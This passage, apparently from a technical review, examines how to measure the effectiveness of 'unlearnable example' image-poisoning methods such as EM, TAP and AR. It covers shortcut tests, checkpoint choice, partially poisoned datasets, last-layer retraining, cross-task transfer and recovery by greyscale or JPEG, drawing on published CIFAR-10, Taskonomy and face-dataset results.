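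If the shortcut account is right, a network trained on an unlearnable dataset should predict the label from the perturbation and make little use of the image. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on a poisoned dataset. They then took clean training images, added a randomly chosen perturbation from the dataset to each, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the label paired with that perturbation in the poisoned dataset.

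For example, a picture of a ship might carry noise made for a frog. A network that follows the noise will label the picture "frog", while one that follows the picture itself will label it "ship". Over many pictures, the second network's labels will match the noise only about 10% of the time, by coincidence.

| Poison | Clean training images, scored by true label | Shuffled training images, scored by the noise's label |
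|---|---|---|
| AR | 11.13% | 99.52% |
| PIL | 22.42% | 96.60% |
| NTGA | 31.33% | 88.96% |
| REM | 20.02% | 17.71% |

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with clean test images that the network had never seen, and the shuffled scores changed by less than half a point. The networks trained on AR and PIL had therefore learned a rule about the noise that works on almost any picture, rather than just memorising the poisoned images.

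A network might have low clean accuracy because it learned a shortcut or because training stalled and it learned nothing. We can distinguish the two cases because only the shortcut gives a high shuffled score.

A network with a high score may still have learned something from the pictures. The PIL network nearly always classified images by the noise when it was present, but it still classified 22.42% of the clean training images correctly, more than twice the chance level.

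REM is an exception, with a shuffled score of only 18% even though it lowers accuracy about as much as EM does. A linear classifier can predict the label from REM's perturbations alone, but a network trained on REM is only given perturbations added to images. The shuffling result suggests that this network relies on how each perturbation combines with its own image, so a perturbation loses most of its effect when moved to another one. A low shuffled score is therefore evidence against a shortcut that works across images, but it doesn't show that the poison is ineffective.

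### The last epoch or the best one?

Test accuracy changes during training, and some poisons take effect only after a delay. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured clean test accuracy after every epoch for networks trained on AR and on class-wise random noise. In both cases it peaked early and then fell to about chance level. They found that the networks learned useful features from the pictures in the first epochs, before the noise corrupted those features.

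The apparent strength of these poisons therefore depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, the experimenter tests. In the main results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, ResNet-18 scored 13.77% after training on data poisoned with AR and 10.03% after training on data with class-wise random noise, so $R$ is 0.96 and 1.00 respectively. Zhu and colleagues trained with four initial learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters, and recorded the highest test accuracy at any point. Test accuracy peaked above 60% with both poisons, which makes $R$ about 0.4 given a clean accuracy of about 94%. Zhu and colleagues say that such peaks almost make the data learnable again.

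*Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that final and peak accuracy do not correlate well across poisons. It recommends judging a poison by peak accuracy, because people who train networks commonly keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy (accuracy on images held back from training), even if they don't suspect a poison. It also finds that peak accuracy is lower for poisons that bring the training loss below 0.5 in fewer epochs. This may be because the network spends less time learning from the images before it finds the shortcut.

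But a trainer may not be able to find the peak. Chen and colleagues used 2,500 held-out perturbed images for validation. Accuracy on these images mostly stayed close to training accuracy because they contained the same kind of perturbation, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. A trainer who scraped all their images from a poisoned source would probably keep a late checkpoint and get a network that performs poorly on clean images.

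With 100 clean, labelled images, the trainer could easily tell a network at 60% accuracy from one at 10%, because the standard errors would be about 5 and 3 points respectively. Someone could collect and label that many photographs in an afternoon.

Using the test set to pick the best checkpoint slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the highest of several hundred scores will include some luck. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so sampling luck explains very little of a rise from 10% to 60%.

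Clean test accuracy at the last epoch is the fairer measure when the trainer has only poisoned images, and accuracy at the best epoch is fairer when the trainer also has a few clean ones. Papers should report both, and should use the same rule to choose the checkpoint of the network trained on clean data.

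## How should the effect be measured when only part of the data is poisoned?

The accuracy drops above come from datasets in which every image is poisoned, but most trainers will have a mixture of poisoned and clean images. Only some people protect their photographs, as *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) notes, and a scraper collects both protected and unprotected ones. Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, add that a trainer can merge an owner's poisoned images with clean ones from a source unknown to the owner.

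Test accuracy stays high when only part of the training data is poisoned. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of CIFAR-10 in which eight different poisons covered between 10% and 90% of the images. With half the images poisoned, clean test accuracy was 89% to 91%, about what a fully clean dataset gives. With 90% poisoned, it was still 70% to 82%. That leaves 5,000 clean images, and a network can learn a good deal from those. Accuracy fell to between 9% and 30% only when they poisoned every image.

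### The clean part as the baseline

A mixed dataset differs from a fully clean one in two ways: it contains poisoned images, and it contains fewer clean ones. Comparing the two therefore mixes up the effect of the poison with the effect of having less data. The comparison that separates them is between the mixed set and its own clean part. If $A(c,p)$ is the clean test accuracy after training on $c$ clean and $p$ poisoned images, the contribution of the poisoned images is

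$$G = A(c,p) - A(c,0).$$

If $G$ is zero, the poisoned images were of no use to the trainer, which is what Liu and colleagues want from a poison. If $G$ is positive, the images helped the trainer, and if it is negative, the trainer would have done better to delete them.

The choice of baseline can change whether poisoning appears to hurt or help accuracy. When EM poisons 80% of CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues get 82.15% accuracy. This is 9 points below their network trained on fully clean data, but 3 points above the 79.22% they get from the 10,000 clean images alone, so including the poisoned images helped the trainer.

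### Did the poisoned images teach the network anything?

Liu and colleagues found that training on 20,000 clean images, 40% of the dataset, gives 88.56% accuracy, and that adding the other 60% in poisoned form makes almost no difference. This is a weak test of unlearnability, because adding the same 30,000 images in clean form would raise accuracy by only about 3 points.

There is more room when clean images are scarce. Starting from 5,000 clean images, Liu and colleagues found that 45,000 poisoned ones improved accuracy by less than 5,000 more clean ones would have. So the poisoned images were worth little, but this does not mean they were worth nothing. Another set of experiments in the same paper, designed to test how easily adversarial examples fool these networks, also includes their ordinary accuracy:

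| Poison on 90% of the images | Clean part alone | Mixed set | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL | 68.78% | 74.81% | +6.0 |
| EM | 69.36% | 70.37% | +1.0 |
| REM | 70.05% | 74.86% | +4.8 |
| TAP | 71.08% | 80.40% | +9.3 |
| LSP | 71.12% | 74.30% | +3.2 |
| NTGA | 70.04% | 71.49% | +1.5 |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | 77.96% | 82.47% | +4.5 |
| AR | 77.96% | 79.55% | +1.6 |

PIL's poisoned images seem to have added 6 points, which is hard to square with the claim that they contribute nothing.

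Some of these differences are noise. The clean part contains no poison, so its accuracy should be about the same in every row, but it ranges from 68.78% to 77.96%. PIL is compared with the lowest of these figures, and the same PIL mixture scores 74.81% here but 76.97% elsewhere in the paper. Depending on which runs are paired, PIL's contribution could be anywhere from −3 to +8 points. Still, all eight contributions are positive, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

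How the baseline was trained probably matters more. Over 100 epochs, a network trained on 50,000 images gets ten times as many updates as one trained on 5,000. For the 88.56% result, Liu and colleagues corrected for this by repeating the clean images until the set was back to full size. For the baselines in the table, they say only that they used "a similarly-sized clean subset", so it is unclear whether they repeated the images there too.

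Judging from their numbers, they probably did not repeat the images here. In the same experiments, PIL's baseline scored 84.21% with 20,000 clean images, more than 4 points below the 88.56% from the repeated set. The baselines for the other poisons were also below 88.56%. The PIL mixture with 20,000 clean images scored 88.43%, which is 4.2 points above PIL's baseline but 0.1 below the repeated-set baseline. Much of the 6-point gain at 90% may also come from the baseline network training for less time.

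Repeating the clean images isn't a perfect correction either, because the network sees each one ten times as often as it would in the mixture and may overfit. A better control might replace each poisoned image with its perturbation on a plain grey background. The network would get the same number of updates and the same shortcut as in the mixture, but without the photographs under the perturbations, so any remaining difference would have to come from those photographs.

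Other experiments find a smaller gain. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, training on 5,000 clean images alone gives 82.64% accuracy, about 14 points more than PIL's baseline for the same amount of data. Adding 45,000 poisoned images raises this by 0.3 to 3.1 points across the six poisons compared. *When Priors Backfire* also reports a small gain from mixing in poisoned images, although its own method, BAIT, lowers accuracy slightly when it covers 10% to 30% of the data. The poisoned images probably teach the network something, but less than a 6-point gain would suggest.

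### The gradient argument

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why poisoned images should neither help nor hinder learning from clean ones. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share of the data, and $L_c$ and $L_u$ the average losses on the clean and poisoned images. The argument has four steps.

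1. The network minimises the loss on the whole mixture, $L = \alpha L_u + (1-\alpha)L_c$.
2. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,[\alpha\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_c]$.
3. For a small step, the change in the clean loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with that movement:
$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\big[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\big].$$
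4. If the two average gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), their dot product is zero and the poisoned images drop out:
$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2.$$

The clean loss then falls as if the network were training on the clean images alone, with the learning rate multiplied by $1-\alpha$. When 90% of the data is poisoned, each step makes a tenth of the progress, but an epoch over the mixture has ten times as many steps as an epoch over the clean part. To first order, a network trained on the mixture should therefore make the same progress per epoch as one trained on the clean part alone.

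The assumption that the two gradients are orthogonal has to hold throughout training. To support it, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. By the tenth epoch, the cosine was between −0.09 and 0.01 for all eight poisons. But it started between 0.62 and 0.73, and after one epoch it was 0.99 or more for five of them. In these early epochs, a step that reduces the loss on poisoned images also reduces it on clean ones, so the poisoned images help. This could account for some of the small gains in the mixing experiments.

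These measurements also come from networks trained on fully poisoned data, whereas the theorem is about mixtures of clean and poisoned data. The gradients could behave differently when the network also trains on clean images.

Nearly orthogonal gradients are not enough to show that the poison is harmless, because even small departures from orthogonality can matter when most of the data is poisoned. Suppose the cosine is −0.08, as it was for PIL by the tenth epoch, and the gradients have equal length. With 90% of the data poisoned, the bracket in step 3 becomes $0.9\times(-0.08)+0.1 = 0.028$ times $\|\nabla L_c\|^2$, instead of 0.1, so the poisoned images would cancel 72% of the progress on clean ones. In practice the effect is likely smaller, because networks fit poisoned images quickly and the gradient on them then shrinks.

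The result is also only first-order. It leaves out how the gradients change during a step, which is safe for tiny steps, but Liu and colleagues start with a learning rate of 0.1. $L_c$ is also the loss on the clean training images, not on test images. Two networks can both fit their 5,000 clean training images perfectly and still differ in test accuracy, which the theorem does not cover.

### A poison that does harm in a mixture

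One result contradicts this picture. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, choose perturbations that make the classes overlap, so that even an ideal classifier would make more mistakes. They poisoned half of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on three datasets:

| Training data | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean half alone | 91.16% |
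| Clean half plus EM images | 92.51% |
| Clean half plus their own poisoned images | 69.68% |

Their images contribute −21.5 points. This figure is measured against the right baseline, so a shortage of clean data cannot explain it. The training setup doesn't explain it either, since Zhang and colleagues use the same network, perturbation budget and number of epochs as Liu and colleagues, and their EM result fits the usual pattern.

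The perturbations are a more likely cause. They tend to move images towards other classes while the labels stay the same, which resembles adding wrong labels. The dot product in the gradient argument would then be negative, and training on the poisoned images would undo some of what the model learns from the clean ones.

TAP also adds features of the wrong class, but does no such harm. With half the data poisoned by TAP, Liu and colleagues got 89.79% accuracy from training on all of it and 88.12% from training on the clean half alone. This is perhaps because TAP's perturbations are linearly separable, so a network can use them as a shortcut to fit the poisoned images and keep a separate rule for clean ones. If the Bayes-error perturbations offer no such shortcut, the network has to fit both kinds of image with the same features, and fitting one interferes with fitting the other. This is a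 guess, but measuring the cosine between the gradients from clean and poisoned images during training on each mixture would test it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure will not lower an estimate of the Bayes error (the error rate of the ideal classifier) even when some images have to stay clean. This does not settle the matter, because the guarantee covers the estimate for the mixed training set, not a network's accuracy on clean test images. The half-poisoned result also looks unusually strong compared with the average they report, where the method lowers accuracy by 8% more than EM.

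Yu and Sakuma also tried to do harm with a mixture of clean and poisoned data, but they needed much larger perturbations. They chose perturbations so that a network trained on the mixture would end up with nearly the same parameters as one trained with wrong labels on the owner's images. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, accuracy was 90.9% at the usual 8/255 and 60.2% at 25/255. They compare both figures with the 94.2% from fully clean data, so part of each drop comes from having fewer clean images. Zhang and colleagues' result at 8/255 is therefore surprising, and another group needs to repeat it before anyone relies on it.

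A trainer can also avoid this kind of harm by checking each data source separately. Yu and Sakuma trained a separate network on each source and identified the poisoned ones every time, because the networks trained on them did badly on clean test images. The trainer can then drop those sources and train on the clean data. The owner still keeps the images from being used, but no longer damages the rest of the model.

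### How many clean images are the poisoned ones worth?

A contribution in percentage points is hard to compare between experiments, because a point is easy to gain at 70% accuracy and hard to gain at 90%. Liu and colleagues instead ask how many extra clean images would have had the same effect. This number, $e$, satisfies

$$A(c+e,\,0) = A(c,\,p).$$

Dividing $e$ by $p$ gives the usefulness of one poisoned image as a fraction of a clean image's usefulness. The ratio is 0 for a perfect poison and 1 for an unmodified image.

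For PIL with 90% of the data poisoned, training on the 5,000 clean images alone gives 68.78% accuracy, and training on 10,000 clean images gives 80.04%. Training on the mixture of 5,000 clean and 45,000 poisoned images gives 74.81%. The poisoned images therefore add 6.03 points, about 54% of the 11.26 points gained by adding 5,000 clean images. By linear interpolation, they are worth about 2,700 clean images, or 6% of a clean image each. The true number is probably a little lower, since accuracy rises faster for the first extra images than for later ones, and lower again if the baseline was undertrained.

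By the same calculation, EM's poisoned images are as useful to the trainer as about 500 clean images, and the equivalent figure for TAP is nearly 5,000. TAP looked like the stronger poison when it covered every image and the trainer used basic augmentation, but in a mixture its images are about ten times as useful as EM's.

These numbers still depend on the training recipe. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, adding EM images to 5,000 clean images raises accuracy by only 2.6 points, but doubling the clean images to 10,000 raises it even less, from 82.64% to 84.30%. By this measure the EM images were worth about 7,100 clean ones, far more than in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. For a reliable number, an experimenter should train several networks at each clean-set size, with the same number of updates as for the mixture, and report the spread.

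### One class or one person

When all the poisoned images belong to one class, the loss of accuracy is confined to that class. Liu and colleagues poisoned only the bird images in CIFAR-10. The network remained accurate and confident on the other nine classes, while its predictions for birds were close to random. The same experiment in *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reduced accuracy on birds to nearly 0%. The network classified birds as other classes but rarely classified other images as birds.

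Overall accuracy would understate this effect. If a network's accuracy falls from 92% to 0% on one of ten classes and stays at 92% on the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 83%. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy for each class. The clean-part baseline for birds is 0%, because without the poisoned images the trainer has no birds, and the network never sees the label "bird". If a network trained with the poisoned images also scores near 0% on birds, those images were about as useful for training as having no bird images.

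*Unlearnable Clusters* tested partial poisoning on 37 cat and dog breeds, leaving some breeds clean and poisoning the rest. The poisoned breeds contributed almost nothing to the network's training, and the paper concludes that poisoning protects only the people who use it.

How this affects one person depends on what the trainer is building. In a face-recognition system with a class for each person, someone who poisons every photograph of themselves is in the same position as the birds. If the trainer also finds a few clean photographs, perhaps from a friend's page, the network can learn the face from those. In a general image classifier, one person's pictures are scattered over many classes. A hundred photographs out of 50,000 are only 0.2% of the data, and test accuracy would barely change whether the owner poisoned them, deleted them or left them alone, so an accuracy drop cannot show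 whether the protection worked for that person.

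## Can a model that scores badly still have learned from the images?

Clean test accuracy depends only on a network's final answers. A network can extract much information from an image and still answer wrongly, as TAP's below-chance scores suggested. An experimenter has to examine what the network computes before its answer to find out what it has learned.

### Good features behind a bad last layer

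An image classifier such as ResNet-18 has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called features. ResNet-18 produces 512 of them. The final classification layer then gives each class $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the features:

$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score. With ten classes, the final layer has only 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million adjustable numbers.

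A model with good features can still score badly if its final layer is bad. Giving each class its neighbour's final-layer weights would ruin a perfect classifier's accuracy without changing the feature extractor.

A shortcut can have a similar effect. Suppose 500 of the features respond to shapes and colours and 12 respond to the poison's noise. The noise predicts the label perfectly during training, so the final layer puts large weights on those 12. Clean images don't contain the noise, so the 12 features take more or less arbitrary values on them, and their large weights make them outweigh the other 500 in the prediction.

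### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting is a way to check for hidden features. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson introduced it in 2022 for networks that rely on misleading cues, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied it to unlearnable datasets:

1. Train ResNet-18 on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs and save a copy after each one.
2. Take a saved copy, discard its final layer, and freeze the extractor so that its parameters can't change.
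3. Run 5,000 random clean training images through the extractor, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit a new final layer to these features and the correct labels, using logistic regression.
5. Measure accuracy on clean test images, repeat for every saved copy, and report the best result.

The new layer learns from clean images, so some of its accuracy doesn't come from the poisoned ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured that part by repeating the procedure with an untrained extractor with random parameters. It reached 35.97% accuracy, well above chance, probably because even random filters pass on some information about colours and coarse shapes. Only accuracy above this level is evidence that the network learned something useful from the poisoned images.

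| Training data | Accuracy with original last layer | Accuracy with retrained last layer | Gain over untrained extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 7.96% | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| Random noise (class-wise) | 10.03% | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| AR | 13.77% | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| Regions-4 (class-wise) | 10.32% | 48.09% | +12.12 |
| OPS | 15.35% | 47.70% | +11.73 |
| LSP | 25.75% | 43.31% | +7.34 |
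| REM | 26.86% | 41.02% | +5.05 |
| EM | 24.56% | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| EM (class-wise) | 14.49% | 34.09% | −1.88 |

Models trained on TAP have the lowest test accuracy in the table but learn the most usable features. TAP is therefore a much stronger poison than EM by test accuracy, the usual measure, but a much weaker one by how usable the features are. Class-wise random noise gives the second-lowest test accuracy and the second most usable features.

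The reversal has exceptions. NTGA has the highest original accuracy and still leaves many usable features. The test detects no usable features with class-wise EM, even though its original accuracy is low. Across all eleven poisons in the study (the table omits a combination of OPS and EM), the rank correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.5. Original accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the extractor has learned.

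TAP and AR also reach their scores in different ways. With TAP, the features improve throughout training while test accuracy stays very low, so the final layer fails to use them. This fits the view that TAP's perturbations contain real features of the wrong class, because a retrained final layer only has to connect those features to the right labels. With AR and random noise, the best features come from the early epochs, when test accuracy also peaks, so retraining the layer may reveal little more than choosing an early checkpoint would.

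### Other networks and other pictures

The amount a poison leaves behind depends on the network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test with two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and with a vision transformer. These are the accuracies with a retrained final layer:

| Training data | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 35.97% | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
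| TAP | 69.99% | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |
| AR | 58.73% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 60.53% |
| EM | 39.56% | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
| EM (class-wise) | 34.09% | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |

The result for TAP holds on all four networks, but AR's gain of 23 points on ResNet-18 shrinks to 1 point on VGG-16 and becomes a loss of 8 points on GoogLeNet. Five of the eleven poisons left GoogLeNet with worse features than it had before training, but the vision transformer gained at least 7 points from every poison, including both versions of EM. An owner who tested EM only on ResNet-18 would conclude that networks learn almost nothing from the images, which is false for the vision transformer.

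The results also depend on the dataset. On SVHN, TAP's features give 87.06% accuracy, compared with 96.33% from clean training. On 100 ImageNet classes, they give only 20.22%, compared with 78.92% from clean training and 3.64% from an untrained extractor. One reason may be that 5,000 clean images provide only 50 per class on this ImageNet subset, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10, which makes it harder to fit a good final layer.

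### How much the test proves

The most practical objection is that the test needs 5,000 clean, labelled images, which is 10% of the training set. A trainer whose images all come from a poisoned source won't have them.

A trainer who has clean images may not need the poisoned extractor. In the mixing experiments of Liu and colleagues, networks trained from scratch on 5,000 clean images did about as well as TAP's retrained network or better, and adding TAP's images to the clean ones helped more than adding any other poison's. Retraining the last layer is therefore useful for diagnosis but a poor way to recover from a poison.

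Even 70% is far below the 94.37% that ResNet-18 reaches after clean training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't report how an extractor trained on clean data scores in this test. If it would score about 94%, which is likely, TAP preserves 58% of the possible gain over random features, AR 39% and EM only 6%.

EM's gain is small enough to doubt. Its 39.56% is the best score from 60 checkpoints, while the untrained extractor was apparently tested only once. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also give the untrained baseline as 40% in two figure captions, which would erase EM's gain. They describe the features from sample-wise EM as no better than random ones. The four poisons that use some form of error-minimising noise have the four lowest scores in the study, so on ResNet-18 this test gives much less reason to doubt the claim of unlearnability for EM than for TAP.

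Sandoval-Segura and colleagues make a stronger claim based on test loss, that every network had learned something useful. After retraining, all the poisoned extractors had a lower loss than the untrained one, even class-wise EM (2.037 compared with 2.379). But assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of 2.303. The untrained extractor had a higher loss than this despite getting 36% of its answers right, so it must have been badly overconfident. Some of the difference in loss may therefore come from how confident the classifiers were.

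A low score also doesn't prove that the features are useless, because the new layer can only take weighted sums and may miss information that a more flexible classifier could use.

### Training on the same images for another task

So far the trainer has wanted a model that predicts the labels the owner expected. But a street photograph can also help train a network to outline cars, estimate distances or fill in missing parts of a picture.

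The shortcut account suggests that most poisons should fail here. A network learning to name rooms can rely on noise that predicts the label "kitchen", but a network learning to estimate the distance to each wall gets little help from that noise and has to use the picture itself.

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, tested this on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks. They trained one network with a ResNet backbone for 100 epochs on four tasks at once: scene classification, finding keypoints (distinctive points in a picture), estimating depth, and 2D segmentation, which divides a picture into regions. The poisons included EM, OPS and AR. They plot the results instead of tabulating them, and report no significant decline on any task compared with clean training. The changes were about as small as those from random noise.

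Ye and colleagues then made EM noise for particular tasks, using the loss from one task, two tasks together, or all of them. This didn't work well either, whether the two tasks were similar (classifying objects and classifying scenes) or quite different (classifying scenes and predicting how light falls on surfaces). They had expected conflicts between tasks to weaken the poison. Because it also failed on similar tasks, they suggested that the noise itself may be fragile too.

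The poisons failed at scene classification, the task they were made for, as well as at the other tasks. These experiments therefore can't show whether a poison that works for classification would transfer to other tasks.

Published numbers for the same collection have the same problem. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks for four tasks on about 25,000 Taskonomy images, with a budget of 8/255. They measured segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. They measured inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture, by FID, a distance between the generated pictures and real ones.

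| Task (measure) | Clean | Random noise | LSP | CUDA | UnSeg | MCT-UEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 41.1 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 21.5 |
| Scene recognition (accuracy) | 71.0% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 45.2% |
| Keypoints (error) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Inpainting (FID) | 59.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.9 | 61.5 | 80.4 |

LSP has almost no effect, even on scene recognition, which is a classification task. All four of its scores are within half a point of those for random noise. One would expect this if its patterns did not match the labels in these experiments, since class-wise noise only works when it matches the labels.

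Qu and colleagues got a very different result on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. CUDA reduced a standard score for instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, from 43.7 to 9.7. It reduced the equivalent score for object detection, which draws a box around each object, from 48.7 to 46.8. So a poison can severely harm training for one task while barely affecting training for a closely related one. The two tasks used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

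In *When Priors Backfire*, the BAIT method optimised perturbations for CIFAR-10 image classification. These perturbations lowered segmentation scores on another dataset, Pascal VOC 2012, but only for several of its classes.

### Poisons built for several tasks

Making a poison for many labels at once is hard because there are so many possible combinations of labels. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces, labels each one for 40 yes-or-no attributes. That allows 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, so an owner can't give each combination its own pattern and expect a network to learn it.

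*MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator network instead. The generator learns one code for each label in each task. It looks up the codes that match a photograph's labels, combines them with a summary of the photograph, and turns the result into a single perturbation within 8/255. Photographs with the same label share a code, so the noise stays fairly consistent within each class. Training also pushes the codes apart so that a network can easily distinguish them. The method can use the objective of EM, TAP or Self-Ensemble Protection.

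Ordinary EM, adapted to all 40 attributes, lowered average accuracy from 91.11% to 75.66% when one network learned all the attributes together. When a separate network learned each attribute, EM lowered accuracy only from 90.35% to 89.91%. The EM version of MTL-UE lowered the accuracy of these separate networks to 74.26%, and the TAP version lowered it to 68.65%.

Many of the attributes are uncommon, so a network that always gave the more common answer would score well above 50%. The network that learned all the attributes together averaged 59.51% after training on the TAP version, which may be below that score. If so, it had learned something about the attributes and was giving wrong answers, as with TAP on CIFAR-10.

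MTL-UE also works on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. On NYUv2, a small collection of indoor scenes, its EM version reduced the segmentation score of a single-task network from 53.16 to 1.65, while ordinary EM reduced it only to 27.03. Depth estimation was less affected, with the relative error rising from about 0.17 to 0.30.

An experiment on UTKFace, another collection of faces, gives the clearest evidence that images can be unlearnable for one task and useful for another. Yu, Xia and colleagues protected some of its three labels and left the others alone. For an unprotected label, they gave every photograph the average of that task's codes, so that the code carried no information about the label. Separate networks then learned each label from the same poisoned photographs:

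| Protected labels | Age accuracy | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.46% | 84.45% | 91.86% |
| Age and race | 10.25% | 19.64% | 90.95% |
| Age and gender | 10.70% | 82.68% | 46.41% |
| Race and gender | 57.11% | 16.52% | 52.97% |

Here the poison clearly works on its intended tasks, unlike the poisons on Taskonomy. Yet a network trained on photographs with protected age and race labels recognises gender almost as well as one trained on clean photographs. When one network learned all three labels together, accuracy on the unprotected label fell by 4 to 8 points, perhaps because the shortcuts affected the features the tasks share.

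MTL-UE requires the owner to choose the tasks in advance and have labels for each. Qu and colleagues try to protect against tasks the owner hasn't thought of. Their method, MCT-UEG, also trains a generator. It first makes a trial update that strengthens the noise against one task, then checks the updated generator on a different task and adjusts the real update to help with both. It also favours solutions that change little when the generator's parameters shift slightly.

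The generator that produced the MCT-UEG scores in the Taskonomy table was trained only on segmentation, in which a user marks an object with a click, a box or a rough outline. It still lowered scene recognition accuracy from 71.0% to 45.2%. A second version, trained on segmentation, object detection and human pose estimation, lowered it to 33.0%. The first version also damaged an image-generation model trained on CIFAR-10, raising its FID from 3.17 to 58.61. These poisons transfer much better than earlier ones did, but a network that still classifies a third of the scenes correctly has learned a good deal from the images.

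### Failing at a task and yielding no information

Images that look normal must still give a trainer some information, even when a model trained on them scores badly. A low score means only that a particular network, trained in a particular way, did badly at predicting a particular label. If the perturbation budget is 8/255, anyone who downloads a poisoned picture knows every pixel value of the original to within eight steps. People can also still see what is in the picture, so a trainer could pay them to describe it.

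A company that wants to stop rivals from copying its product may only need their models to fail at the task that makes its photographs valuable, such as classifying skin diseases. It should still avoid TAP if the rivals have some clean images, and test any other task for which the photographs could be sold.

An owner worried about privacy needs more than low test accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that a poisoned network's features may still encode information that the owner did not want in any system. For example, the UTKFace results show that someone who protected only the age and race labels of their photographs would still be helping to train a gender classifier.

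Some privacy risks don't involve training on the photographs. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between unlearnable examples, which limit what a model can learn from released images, and filters that hide a person's identity from recognition systems. A photograph can be useless for training and still let an existing face-recognition system identify the person in it.

However, a network can learn usable features without leaking personal information. The CIFAR-10 tests measure whether a network can tell ships from frogs, not whether it has learned anything about the owner of a particular photograph. A more relevant test would train one extractor on a collection of faces that includes a person's poisoned photographs, and another on the same collection without them. It would then retrain each network's final layer on a few clean pictures of that person and compare how well the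 two networks recognise the person in new pictures.

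## Does the accuracy drop survive a change in training?

The usual accuracy drop describes a trainer who downloads the images and runs a standard recipe on them. A real trainer can choose any recipe, and can keep the images until someone invents a better one. Worst-case accuracy takes this into account. It is the best clean test accuracy that any known recovery method achieves with the poisoned data:

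$$A^* = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \text{Acc}\big(f_r(D_u),\, D_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Here $D_u$ is the unlearnable dataset, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of methods that experimenters have tried (including plain training), and $f_r(D_u)$ is the network that method $r$ produces. "Worst" means worst for the data owner. The figure is a lower bound on what a trainer could achieve, because an untried method might do better.

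Recovery methods often lower accuracy on clean data too, so the baseline for each result should be the same method's accuracy on clean images. If a method gives 81% on poisoned data and 84% on clean data, the poison accounts for only 3 points of the lost accuracy.

Whether the drop survives also depends on how much clean data the trainer has. Deep feature reweighting needs 5,000 clean images, while most of the methods here can run on the poisoned images alone. Even then, the trainer needs a few clean, labelled images to find out which method worked.

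### Cleaning the images first

The simplest recovery method converts the pictures to greyscale, replacing each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average. Changes that differ between the colours partly cancel, as they do when SSIM is computed in greyscale. Liu and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on EM from 24.82% to 89.15%, about the same as the 88.84% they got from clean greyscale images. The trainer therefore loses about 2.6 points of accuracy because the images lack colour, and the poison causes no further loss.

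Greyscale also raised accuracy to 82.79% on LSP but had little effect on several poisons that stay within 8/255. Accuracy was still 19.38% on TAP, 17.01% on PIL and 9.61% on Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP).

JPEG compression removes a different kind of pattern. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for most of the finer patterns and at lower quality settings.

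Changing each of a block's 64 pixels by at most 8 can shift the weight of any one pattern by at most 64, the L2 norm of a change of 8 at every pixel. In JPEG's standard brightness table at quality 10, the steps for 45 of the 64 patterns are larger than 128, twice that shift, so a perturbation within the budget can't move those weights from zero to the next multiple. At quality 90 no step is larger than 24, which lets much more of the perturbation survive.

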